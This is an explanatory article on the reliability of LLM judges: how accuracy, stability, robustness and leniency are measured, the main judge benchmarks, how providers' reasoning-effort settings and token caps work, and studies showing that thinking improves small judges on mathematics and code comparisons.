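# How reasoning effort and long inputs affect the reliability of LLM judges

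## How an LLM judge works and how its reliability is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares outputs, usually those of other language models. Developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, mark answers that no simple program can check, and supply the reward signal for training new models. Paying people to evaluate the outputs instead is slow and expensive, and it may be difficult to find enough qualified readers for a hard mathematical proof.

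Many recent LLM judges are reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much reasoning they produce. The inputs they judge have also grown, from a few paragraphs of chatbot text to whole documents and records of AI agents' work. Either change could make verdicts more or less trustworthy, but trustworthiness covers several properties, and a judge can have one without the others.

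*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges. It had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compare pairs of answers that six chatbots gave to 80 two-turn questions, and checked its choices against about 3,000 votes from 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and every pair on which GPT-4's choice changed when the two answers swapped places. When ties are included and GPT-4's inconsistent choices are counted as ties, agreement on the first-turn questions was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans, compared with 33% for random guessing.

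### One judgment from start to finish

An LLM judge works from a prompt, such as the one Zheng and colleagues published. That prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and not to let the order or length of the answers influence its decision. The user's question and the two answers follow, with each answer between a start marker and an end marker. The prompt also instructs the model to give a short explanation and then a verdict as a letter in double square brackets, with A or B for the better answer and C for a tie.

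Many prompts also contain a rubric, which spells out what earns credit, or a reference answer, which is a known correct solution for comparison. A reference can greatly reduce grading errors. On ten mathematics questions, each tried in both answer orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut the failures to 6, and including a solution that GPT-4 had written separately cut them to 3. The sample is small, but the result fits another finding in the same study, that GPT-4 sometimes misjudged answers to problems it could solve when asked on their own, because it repeated the mistakes in the answers it was grading.

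The model receives all this text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one request, normally counting the input, the thinking and the answer. Comparing two 60,000-token reports therefore takes up 120,000 tokens before the judge produces anything.

An ordinary model now starts on its visible reply, while a reasoning model first produces thinking tokens, which contain its intermediate reasoning. Users often cannot see these tokens but do pay for them. Early reasoning models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *J4R* that DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning can draw out this reasoning ability by having the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing the attempts that end correctly.

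The same recipe works for judging itself. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges on 22,000 pairs in which one response was worse by construction, and rewarded them for choosing the other one. The trained judges came to list evaluation criteria, write a reference answer of their own and recheck each response against it. In the notation of that paper, a pairwise judgment is

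(x, a, b) → (t, y)

where x is the instruction, a and b are the two responses, t is the thinking and y is the verdict. The order matters. The model generates y after t, one token at a time, so the verdict depends on whatever the thinking contains, including any slip in it. Two runs on the same input can also produce different thinking and so arrive at different verdicts.

Finally, a program has to find the verdict in the judge's reply, a step called parsing. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) asked judges for a score of 0, 1, 6 or 7 and counted 6 or 7 as a pass. Under 2% of calls returned no readable score at first, in some cases because the reasoning hit the 32,000-token output limit before reaching a conclusion, and Grayzel ran those calls again. Counting them as errors instead would have lowered the judge's reported accuracy. The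 effect can be large with weaker models. One small judge that Xu and colleagues tested scored 16% on a hard test set, but they flagged systematic problems with its output format, so the score reflects both bad judgment and bad formatting.

### Pairwise, pointwise and binary judging

*From Generation to Judgment*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), describes the judging formats with one formula, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ). The judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. Judging is pointwise when n = 1, pairwise when n = 2, and listwise when n is larger.

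In pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two responses. This suits cases where quality is hard to put on a scale, because the judge sees both responses and only has to find the difference between them. The drawback is the number of calls. Comparing every pair among 20 responses takes 190 calls, or 380 if the experimenter runs each pair in both orders.

Pointwise judging gives one response a score or a pass/fail verdict. Judging 20 responses takes only 20 calls, and there is no response order to swap because each call contains one response. But two responses of slightly different quality may get the same score. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

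Binary judging sorts answers into pass or fail. The experimenter can ask the judge for that verdict directly or apply a threshold to its score, as Grayzel did. A threshold can count a small difference in scores as disagreement and a large one as agreement. If the pass mark is 6 out of 7, a human grade of 5 and a judge's grade of 6 count as disagreement, but a human grade of 5 and a judge's grade of 0 count as agreement because both are fails.

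### Accuracy, stability, robustness and direction of error

Researchers use "reliable" for at least four properties, and they measure each with a different comparison.

| Property | What the experimenter compares | Typical measure | Needs trusted labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The verdict and a trusted label | Judge accuracy: share of verdicts that match | Yes |
| Stability | Two runs with identical input and settings | Flip rate: how often the two verdicts differ | No |
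| Robustness | Verdicts before and after an irrelevant change | Position consistency: share of pairs whose verdict survives swapping the order | No |
| Direction of error | Wrong passes and wrong fails | Leniency: share of errors that pass a bad answer | Yes |

As the last column shows, anyone can measure stability and robustness by running the judge again, but measuring accuracy requires someone to establish the right answers first. This makes it tempting for researchers to treat stability and robustness as substitutes for accuracy.

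A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose two responses answer the question 17 × 24. One reaches 398 after six lines of tidy working, and the other gives only the correct answer, 408. A judge that always picks the response with more working will pick 398 in all ten of ten runs, and will still pick it after the responses swap positions. Its flip rate is zero and its position consistency is 100%, but its accuracy on this pair is zero. A majority vote over many runs would not help, because every run contains the same error.

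An LLM judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with humans. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average of nine human annotators at 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The humans correlated with each other at 0.967, so vague human standards can hardly explain the judges' low correlations. Both judges were small and far from the current frontier, so the size of the gap may not carry over to stronger models, but consistency and agreement with humans are separate properties whatever the model's size.

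Stability also sets the baseline for measuring the effect of changing a setting, such as reasoning effort. The switch rate is how often the verdict changes when the setting does. If two runs at the same setting already disagree on 5% of items, a switch rate of 6% is mostly noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a similar level of instability, with a flip rate of 4.94% on one pairwise benchmark, even at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) accounts for this noise by counting only the change between two judge setups that exceeds the disagreement within each setup.

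The direction of a judge's errors matters because two judges can be about equally accurate and still be wrong in different ways. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. On 90 proofs with human grades, their correlations with the human grades were 0.742 and 0.766. But when both graded the same write-ups with the same rubrics, Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades were 0.34 points higher on average. It gave partial credit to work that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at zero, though it was also more reluctant to award a full seven. A researcher who used one judge for one student model and the other judge for a second could mistake the difference in grading for an improvement in the student model.

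### Correcting agreement for chance

Plain accuracy can overstate a judge's reliability when one verdict is much more common than the other. In Grayzel's sample of 200 proofs, human graders passed 57 and failed 143. A judge that failed every proof without reading any would agree with them 71.5% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement pₒ, subtracts the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

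κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For example, suppose a judge passes 60 proofs, including 45 of the 57 that humans passed.

| | Human pass | Human fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge pass | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge fail | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

The two agree on 45 + 128 = 173 proofs, so pₒ = 173/200 = 0.865. Chance agreement, pₑ, is how often they would agree if each kept its pass rate but assigned passes at random. Both would pass a proof with probability 0.300 × 0.285 = 0.0855, and both would fail it with probability 0.700 × 0.715 = 0.5005, so pₑ = 0.586. Kappa is then (0.865 − 0.586) / (1 − 0.586) = 0.279 / 0.414, or about 0.67.

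The judge that fails everything has an observed agreement of 0.715. Its chance agreement is also 0.715 (0 × 0.285 + 1 × 0.715), so its kappa is 0.

The same table shows whether the judge errs more often toward passing or failing. Of its 27 mistakes, 15 were wrong passes, so its leniency is 15/27, or 56%. The table also gives the judge's balanced accuracy, which *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, defines as the average of the share of true passes that the judge passes and the share of true fails that it fails. These shares are 45/57 and 128/143, which average 0.84. The judge that fails everything gets 0.5.

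The natural comparison for a judge's kappa is the kappa between two humans. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers and an LLM judge each marked 200 rubric items. The judge agreed with the first reviewer on 89.5% of them, for a kappa of 0.69, while the two humans agreed with each other on 94.5%, for a kappa of 0.82. The judge's raw agreement is three points higher than in the worked example, but its kappa is almost the same because chance agreement was also higher. Most of the judge's errors were lenient. The paper describes leniency as preferable to strictness for a benchmark that ranks models, but this holds only if the leniency favors all the models about equally.

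Krippendorff's alpha and rank correlation are also common in this literature. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can be used with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with either categories or graded scales. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Adding two points to every score in one set does not change the rank correlation, so it cannot detect a judge that is uniformly lenient.

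### The main test sets for judges

Three test sets recur in studies of judge accuracy, and their labels come from quite different places.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, in four main sections: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. It was designed for reward models, which give responses numerical scores and guide the training of other models, but researchers also use it to test LLM judges. A judge that guessed would pick the chosen response 50% of the time. Some chat labels are based on which model wrote the response (GPT-4 Turbo is preferred to the much weaker Alpaca 7B) or on earlier ratings. In the safety section, the judge should prefer refusals of dangerous requests and answers to harmless ones that merely contain alarming words. The reasoning section makes up nearly half the set and includes pairs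 of correct and buggy code. Its mathematics pairs set a human-written solution against a wrong one from a model, so a judge might choose correctly by recognizing human style without checking any mathematics.

The set soon became too easy. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) noted that the best model scored up to 97% on the set's mathematics and code pairs, and suspected that similar data had leaked into training.

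Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains. Most items have one correct response among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, and models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The source of the labels varies by domain:

- For precise instruction following ("answer without the letter u"), small programs check whether the response obeys.
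- In mathematics, majority voting among sampled answers proposes the label and a person verifies it.
- Safety labels come from rubrics and human checking.
- For focus, meaning whether a response stays on topic, the rejected responses answer a slightly altered prompt. The researchers checked the method rather than every item.
- Factuality labels come from two LLMs that must agree on whether a response is accurate, with spot checks by people.
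- The ties domain has hand-made questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.

The factuality labels deserve some caution because a judge that scores well there is agreeing with other LLMs, and only on responses that two LLMs labeled the same way. In the ties domain, a judge that must pick one best response has no single right choice, so *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops that domain. It shows judges the four responses for each remaining item in shuffled order.

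JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell a correct response from an incorrect one when both look plausible. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers, sampled several responses to each from GPT-4o, and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect responses. A program checked each response against the known answer, and a second model screened out cases where a response was marked wrong only because of its formatting. The resulting 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42). Because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, their style gives little indication of which is correct. However, the labels depend only on final answers, so a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

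Building the test this way also makes it harder for the model that wrote the responses. Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test with responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a judge, that model was 64.3% accurate on the GPT-4o pairs but 44.8% accurate on its own.

### Why scoring both orders lowers the figures

JudgeBench shows the judge each pair of responses twice, swapping their order the second time. The judge gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. It gets no credit if it calls a tie both times or picks a different response each time.

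If ties are set aside, requiring a judge to be right in both orders lowers its score by half the share of inconsistent pairs. Suppose the judge is right in both orders on a share c of pairs, wrong in both on a share w, and right in only one on a share i. If each pair is shown once, in random order, the judge gets all of the first group right and on average half of the last, so its single-order accuracy is c + i/2. Its both-orders score is c.

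Xu and colleagues report that CompassJudger-7B, a small specialized judge, was right in both orders on 49.14% of JudgeBench pairs and consistent on 68.86%. It was therefore inconsistent on 31.14% and wrong in both orders on 19.72%, which implies a single-order accuracy of about 64.7%. So one paper could report this judge's accuracy as 65% and another as 49%, depending on whether the judge must be right in both orders for a pair to count as correct. Discarding the inconsistent pairs would give a third figure, about 71%. The pairs it got wrong in both orders would remain, because swapping the order cannot expose those errors.

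Scoring a judge in both orders also changes the baseline for guessing. A judge that flips a coin on each run is right in both orders only 25% of the time, and one that always picks the first response scores zero, though both would get 50% under single-order scoring. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's 50.86% with a bare prompt as no better than random guessing, which is too harsh, because independent guesses would have scored about 25%. A judge that guessed would score 50% only if it picked the same response in both orders.

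Papers often mix the two rules in one table. Whitehouse and colleagues score RewardBench on a single random order and JudgeBench on both orders, and their larger judge gets 93.3% on the first and 60.0% on the second. JudgeBench's harder questions and the stricter rule each account for some of that gap, but the two scores don't show how much. Scores also differ under the same rule and on the same 350 pairs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9% in that paper, 73.1% in Tan and colleagues' and 74.9% in Xu and colleagues'. Each group chose its own prompt.

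## What a reasoning effort setting controls

Besides writing the prompt, an experimenter usually has to choose how much the judge should think before giving its verdict. Providers offer four kinds of control: an on/off switch, a named effort level, a cap on thinking tokens, and an adaptive mode in which the model adjusts how much it thinks. Many models combine two or more of these. With any of these controls, the model may think much more or less than the setting's name suggests.

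### Turning thinking on and off

The simplest control turns reasoning on or off. Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains how this works in Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. A reasoning model's output normally begins with a block of thinking between an opening and a closing marker. When the user sets enable_thinking=False, the software that formats the prompt writes an empty block at the start of the reply, so the model continues as if it had finished thinking and produces the answer. This works because Alibaba trained Qwen3 on some examples with reasoning inside the block and others with an empty block followed by a short answer.

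With an open model, anyone can check the result by reading the full output. The comparison is also unusually well controlled. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Entertain, then Cancel* that Qwen3's "on" and "off" prompts differ only by the empty block, while the weights stay the same.

Some of the newest commercial models no longer let users turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, according to OpenAI, and Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a request disables thinking. A study that uses either model as a judge can therefore compare different amounts of reasoning but can't test the model without it.

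### Named effort levels

An effort level is a word, such as "low" or "high", that the user sends with the request. In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the word becomes a line in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. OpenAI has not published how its closed models handle the setting, but Raschka presumes they work similarly.

The line would do little in a model whose developer had not trained for it. One way to train for it is to make thinking tokens more expensive at low effort. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, takes effort as a number e between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, the company put this number in the system message and adjusted the cost of each token to match. It has not published the exact reward, but the general idea is

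reward = task score − λ(e) × tokens used

where λ(e) is the cost per token, which is higher when e is lower. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a token costs 0.0001 points at low effort and 0.00001 at high effort. Another 4,000 tokens of checking would then cost 0.4 points at low effort and 0.04 at high effort. At low effort the checking pays off only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 40 percentage points, compared with 4 points at high effort. Moonshot's Kimi K3 learned from a harsher rule. On problems with checkable answers, any reply that exceeded its token budget earned −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer within the budget.

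An effort level is therefore a learned tendency. Each developer decides how strong to make it and uses its own names and defaults. The table draws on OpenAI's guide, Anthropic's *Effort* page and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*. For Google's newer models, it also uses a third-party library's documentation on docs.rs.

| Provider | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max (each model accepts only some) | Varies; medium on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol |
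| Anthropic | low, medium, high, xhigh, max (older models lack some) | high; medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Google, Gemini 3 series | minimal, low, medium, high (varies by model) | high on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro; medium on Gemini 3.5 Flash |

A judging script that leaves the level unset can behave differently after a model update. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* page gives the default as medium for OpenAI's models before GPT-5.1 and none for GPT-5.1, so such a script would have stopped using reasoning when its owner switched to GPT-5.1. The default also drops from high to medium between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Even an explicit level may have a different effect on a new model, since Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5.

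Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google describes its levels as relative allowances, so neither company promises a particular amount of thinking.

### Token caps and budget forcing

A thinking budget is a number of tokens. For Gemini 2.5 models, Google lets users set it to 0 to turn thinking off or −1 to let the model decide how much to think. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Validation.ThinkingConfig*, the documentation for a third-party library, gives a range of 0 to 24,576 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 128 to 32,768 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cannot turn thinking off. Anthropic's older models also accept a budget, but Claude Opus 4.7 and later return an error if given one, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Both companies have moved their newer models to named levels.

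People who run open models can enforce a thinking budget themselves by inserting text into the model's output. Muennighoff and colleagues described this technique, called budget forcing, in 2025. The software counts thinking tokens as the model generates them. At the limit, it inserts the marker that ends the thinking, sometimes after a phrase telling the model to stop and answer, and the model then gives its answer. To extend the thinking, the software replaces the model's closing marker with a word such as "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

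When a model's reasoning is cut off, it must answer from what it has worked out so far. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to do this by cutting reasoning traces at random points and having the model give the original final answer. Alibaba's Qwen3 gained the ability without explicit training for it, as a result of being trained with a switch that turns reasoning on or off.

Qwen3's stop phrase mentions limited time, which could itself affect the answer. Kou and colleagues compared the phrase with the closing marker alone in a study of whether models take "some" to imply "not all". With a budget of 1,024 tokens, thinking made Qwen3-8B choose the "not all" reading less often, by 21.8 percentage points with the phrase and 24.4 points without it. The wording therefore made little difference, but the size of the budget changed the direction of the effect. Stopping the model after 128 tokens made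 the "not all" reading 37.2 points more common than with no thinking, while letting it finish naturally made it 28.2 points less common. Results from a small forced budget may therefore show the opposite of the effect of full thinking.

### Adaptive thinking

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* page says that with adaptive thinking, Claude assesses each request and decides whether to think and for how long, so the user doesn't set an amount. The effort level guides that decision. At high effort Claude almost always thinks, at medium it may skip thinking on simple queries, and at low it keeps thinking to a minimum. Google says its Gemini 3 models also think dynamically by default. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level.

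A single run of an adaptive judge can therefore include some verdicts with long reasoning and others with none. This may be a problem for pairs that look easy but contain a subtle error, because they might get the least reasoning. An average token count would not show this variation, so researchers need the count for each verdict.

OpenAI reports the number of thinking tokens with each response, and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* page describes a similar count. The Gemini API returns only the final output by default, but Google's *Gemini thinking* page explains how to request thought summaries.

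### Requested effort and actual thinking

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared the requested effort with the average number of thinking tokens models used in *TaxoBench*, a benchmark that has models sort research papers into categories. They ran eight models at the lowest effort level each endpoint accepted and again at "high", with the same prompts.

| Model | Lowest level accepted | Thinking tokens at lowest | Thinking tokens at high |
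|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none | 0 | 4,091 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 0 | 2,541 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | minimal | 2,717 | 7,771 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | minimal | 3,791 | 12,797 |
| Kimi K3 | minimal | 1,190 | 4,187 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | minimal | 10,182 | 10,164 |
| Grok 4 | minimal | 970 | 924 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | minimal | not reported | not reported |

Only the two OpenAI models stopped thinking at their lowest level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4 thought about as much at "minimal" as at "high", so comparing the two levels in either model would show almost nothing about the effect of thinking. The same level name can also mean very different amounts of thinking across providers. At "high", Qwen3.8-Max used about 14 times as many tokens as Grok 4, and even at "minimal" it used more than GPT-5.6 Sol did at "high". These figures come from one task and would differ for judging.

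Some requested settings have no effect. In an earlier round of the same study, Gemini 3 Pro produced identical outputs on all 72 test items with thinking supposedly on and off, because the endpoint accepted the setting but ignored it. Services that pass requests on to several providers can also change the requested level. On Gemini 3 models, the shared effort setting in Vercel's service converts "low" to low and every other level, including "minimal", to high.

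Even when a provider does turn thinking off, the model may reason in its visible output instead. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models and used GPT-5.5 to check whether the text before each answer contained a reasoning step. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.5's classifications 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. Visible reasoning was less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes/no questions.

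Lei and colleagues also tried stricter instructions to give only the answer. On open-ended questions, these raised the share of answer-only replies from near zero to roughly 40%, averaged over the five models that could fully disable thinking. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on those questions but stayed relatively stable on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what a judge faces when it chooses between two responses. But judge prompts often request an explanation before the verdict, as Zheng and colleagues' does. With that kind of prompt, a judge with thinking turned off still reasons in its explanation, so comparing thinking on and off means comparing long hidden reasoning with short visible reasoning.

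Prompts are also an unreliable way to reduce hidden thinking. Anthropic reports in a later version of its *Steering thinking* page that, at medium effort or above, asking Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating did not stop it from thinking.

Conversely, a model may use very little of a large budget. In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash find quotations in long transcripts of the US Congress. Given a large thinking budget, the model typically used only about 600 to 850 tokens. With the worst prompt layout, this thinking raised accuracy from roughly 37% to between 72% and 77%. Doubling the budget would probably have changed little, because the model used far less than it was allowed. McCammon's abstract calls the 600 to 850 tokens "a modest reasoning budget", but that figure is the amount used, not the budget.

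A very small cap on thinking tokens can be equally misleading. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether models would choose unlawful questions for job interviews. To suppress thinking, its main experiment set effort to "none" for two Qwen models and capped Gemini 2.5 Pro at one thinking token. GeminiEx gives that model's minimum as 128, so the returned token count would be needed to show whether thinking was off.

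### What else changes with the setting

Changing the effort level often changes the prompt. Anthropic inserts the effort value into the text that Claude receives, and Nemotron's medium-effort mode adds an instruction to the user's latest message. Effort can also affect the visible reply. According to Anthropic, the setting applies to every token Claude produces, including its explanations, although it barely changes reply length on Claude Fable 5.2. On other models, a judge at low effort might think less and write a shorter explanation, and either change could affect the verdict.

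Temperature is another confound. Researchers often set it to 0 to make judges more repeatable, but Claude's thinking mode does not allow changes to temperature, according to AWS's *Extended thinking* page for Amazon Bedrock. The library documentation on docs.rs no longer recommends changing it on Gemini 3 models. Nghiem and colleagues ran their main experiment at temperature 0 with several Claude models. Anyone who repeated those Claude runs with thinking on would also have to change the temperature, so they could not attribute a difference in the results to thinking alone. This is a bigger problem for studies of stability, because temperature itself can affect how often verdicts flip.

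### How thinking can crowd out the verdict

Thinking tokens also use up the room for the verdict. Most providers let users cap the total output, and that cap covers both the thinking and the reply. Under a 4,096-token cap, a judge that spends 3,900 tokens on thinking has

4,096 − 3,900 = 196

tokens left. That is plenty for a single letter, but it may not be enough for an explanation followed by a letter. If the thinking takes all 4,096 tokens, there is no verdict at all. OpenAI marks such a response "incomplete" and still charges for the tokens.

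Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the cost of a shared cap, mainly on mathematics problems. They gave Qwen3-8B 1,319 grade-school problems with a cap of 512 tokens. It solved 93.1% with thinking off and only 56.9% with thinking on. The following formula explains the drop:

accuracy = F × α_c + (1 − F) × α_t

F is the share of replies that finish within the cap, α_c is the accuracy of those replies, and α_t is the accuracy of the replies that the cap cuts off. With thinking on, 37.4% of replies finished, and 99.0% of these were correct. The cap cut off the other 62.6%, and only 31.8% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was therefore 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. The 99.0% probably overstates the benefit of thinking, since easier problems tend to need less of it and so are more likely to finish within the cap.

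Accuracy with thinking on caught up with accuracy with thinking off only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. On harder competition problems, it was still lower at that cap, at 54.8% with thinking on and 68.4% with it off. Larger models can lose even more accuracy because they tend to reason at greater length. With the 512-token cap, Qwen3.5-27B solved 18.4% of the grade-school problems with thinking on and 95.5% with it off. The same pattern appeared on five other reasoning tasks, but none of the experiments involved judging, so the numbers may not carry over to it.

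The mechanism should also apply to judges, because a judge's verdict comes after its thinking. A judge's truncated reply may be even harder to score. Nie and colleagues could often extract a number from unfinished mathematics, but a program that looks for a letter in double brackets will find nothing if the judge never produced one. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of the verdicts it completes and runs out of room on 10% of pairs. Counting the missing verdicts as errors gives an accuracy of 72%. Dropping them gives 80%, but the test then excludes the pairs that needed the most thinking, which may also be the hardest. If higher effort makes the thinking longer and the cap stays the same, measured accuracy may fall even though the reasoning has improved.

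The easiest remedy is to raise the cap. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, and Anthropic suggests starting at 64,000 for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels. Nie and colleagues also tried giving the answer a separate token limit, by passing unfinished reasoning to a second call with thinking off. With a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, their system solved 74.0% of the competition problems, compared with 71.0% when thinking and the answer shared the cap. Raising the cap does not help when a long input has nearly filled the context window.

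### What an effort comparison needs to log

Before researchers can tell whether more effort makes a judge more accurate, they need to know that the judge actually thought more and that nothing else changed. For each condition, they should record:

- the exact parameter they sent, along with the model version and the endpoint, even if they used the default;
- the number of thinking tokens returned for each verdict, since an average can combine long reasoning with none;
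- the output cap, the number of replies that hit it, and whether the accuracy figure counts those replies as errors;
- the temperature, including any value that the provider fixes when thinking is on.

Zhang and colleagues recorded both the effort parameter and the token count for every call in their main tests. They found no evidence in these records that Claude Sonnet 5's thinking differed between its two settings, so they did not use that pair as evidence about reasoning.

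## When turning reasoning on makes a judge more accurate

Turning reasoning on makes small LLM judges much more accurate at comparing mathematical solutions, code, and answers that look about equally good. It changes little on easy comparisons and can make a judge worse on some questions of safety or factual knowledge. The best evidence comes from models that can run with reasoning on or off.

### Mathematics, code and close comparisons

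In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. They turned reasoning on and off with Qwen3's thinking switch, kept the prompt wording the same and showed each pair of responses in both orders. They treat 50% as the guessing score, which implies that they averaged accuracy over the two orders rather than requiring the judge to be right in both.

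They also tried to improve the judge with reasoning turned off. They added three, five or seven solved examples, a written rubric, or a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the prompt, and they tried combining several verdicts into one. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy in percent. The last column gives the estimated computation relative to the plain judge, averaged over the four sections.

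| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.09 | 61.73 | 84.46 | 77.77 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples | 94.27 | 69.41 | 91.69 | 79.15 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.16 | 68.86 | 95.34 | 78.52 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.11 | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
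| Thinking | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised accuracy by 19 points in the Reasoning section, which contains the mathematics and code, and by almost as much in Chat Hard, which includes pairs where the worse response reads well but answers a slightly different request. In the ordinary Chat section, the judge was already right 95% of the time without thinking, so there was little room to improve.

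The accuracy gain is what remains after subtracting the items the judge got right only without thinking. On Chat Hard, the 4B judge got 22.53% of items right only with thinking and 3.96% right only without it. In the Reasoning section, the shares were 16.58% and 1.72%. Some of these differences are probably noise, since two runs at the same setting can also disagree, but noise alone would not produce such a large gap in favor of thinking.

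The results were similar in other languages. On a random fifth of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the test, thinking raised the 4B judge's average accuracy from 75.57% to 84.45%. Accuracy rose in all 23 languages, with gains ranging from 4.8 points for Simplified Chinese to 13.1 for Persian. Accuracy in the Chat section again stayed about the same.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the TaxoBench researchers, reports a similar comparison on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. It tested the 1.7B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, at the same temperature. On all three test sets, the largest gains for the extra computation were in mathematics and coding. Accuracy on safety and knowledge questions improved little and sometimes fell.

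Reasoning raised average accuracy on the test data from 70.04% to 78.35% for the 1.7B judge, from 81.96% to 86.50% for the 4B judge, and from 82.20% to 87.86% for the 8B judge. The judges without reasoning still wrote a short explanation before the verdict, so these gains are in addition to any from a short explanation.

The two studies share a model family and one test set, so they are not fully independent. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on JudgeBench, where a program had checked which response was correct. The average gain depends heavily on the mix of questions. Half of the JudgeBench pairs they used involve knowledge questions, so the overall score gives a lot of weight to a domain where reasoning helps little.

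### Why a rubric did better on safety

Safety was the only section in which Jayarao and colleagues found a method more accurate than thinking. The 4B judge reached 95.34% accuracy with the rubric, compared with 87.70% with thinking. The gap was larger for the 1.7B judge, whose accuracy rose from 71.59% to 84.46% with the rubric but only to 71.69% with thinking.

Their explanation is that safety judging means applying a policy. If a judge hasn't been told whether the policy favors a polite refusal or a cautious partial answer, it can't settle the question by thinking longer. In mathematics, the judge can work out the correct answer itself.

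The rubric result probably overstates what a rubric would achieve in practice. Each subset of the benchmark had its own rubric, and the one for dangerous requests specified refusal as the correct behavior, which gave the judge part of the answer. In ordinary use, a judge would first have to decide whether the request was dangerous or only sounded that way. The rubric was also never tested together with thinking, and the combination might have done better than either alone.

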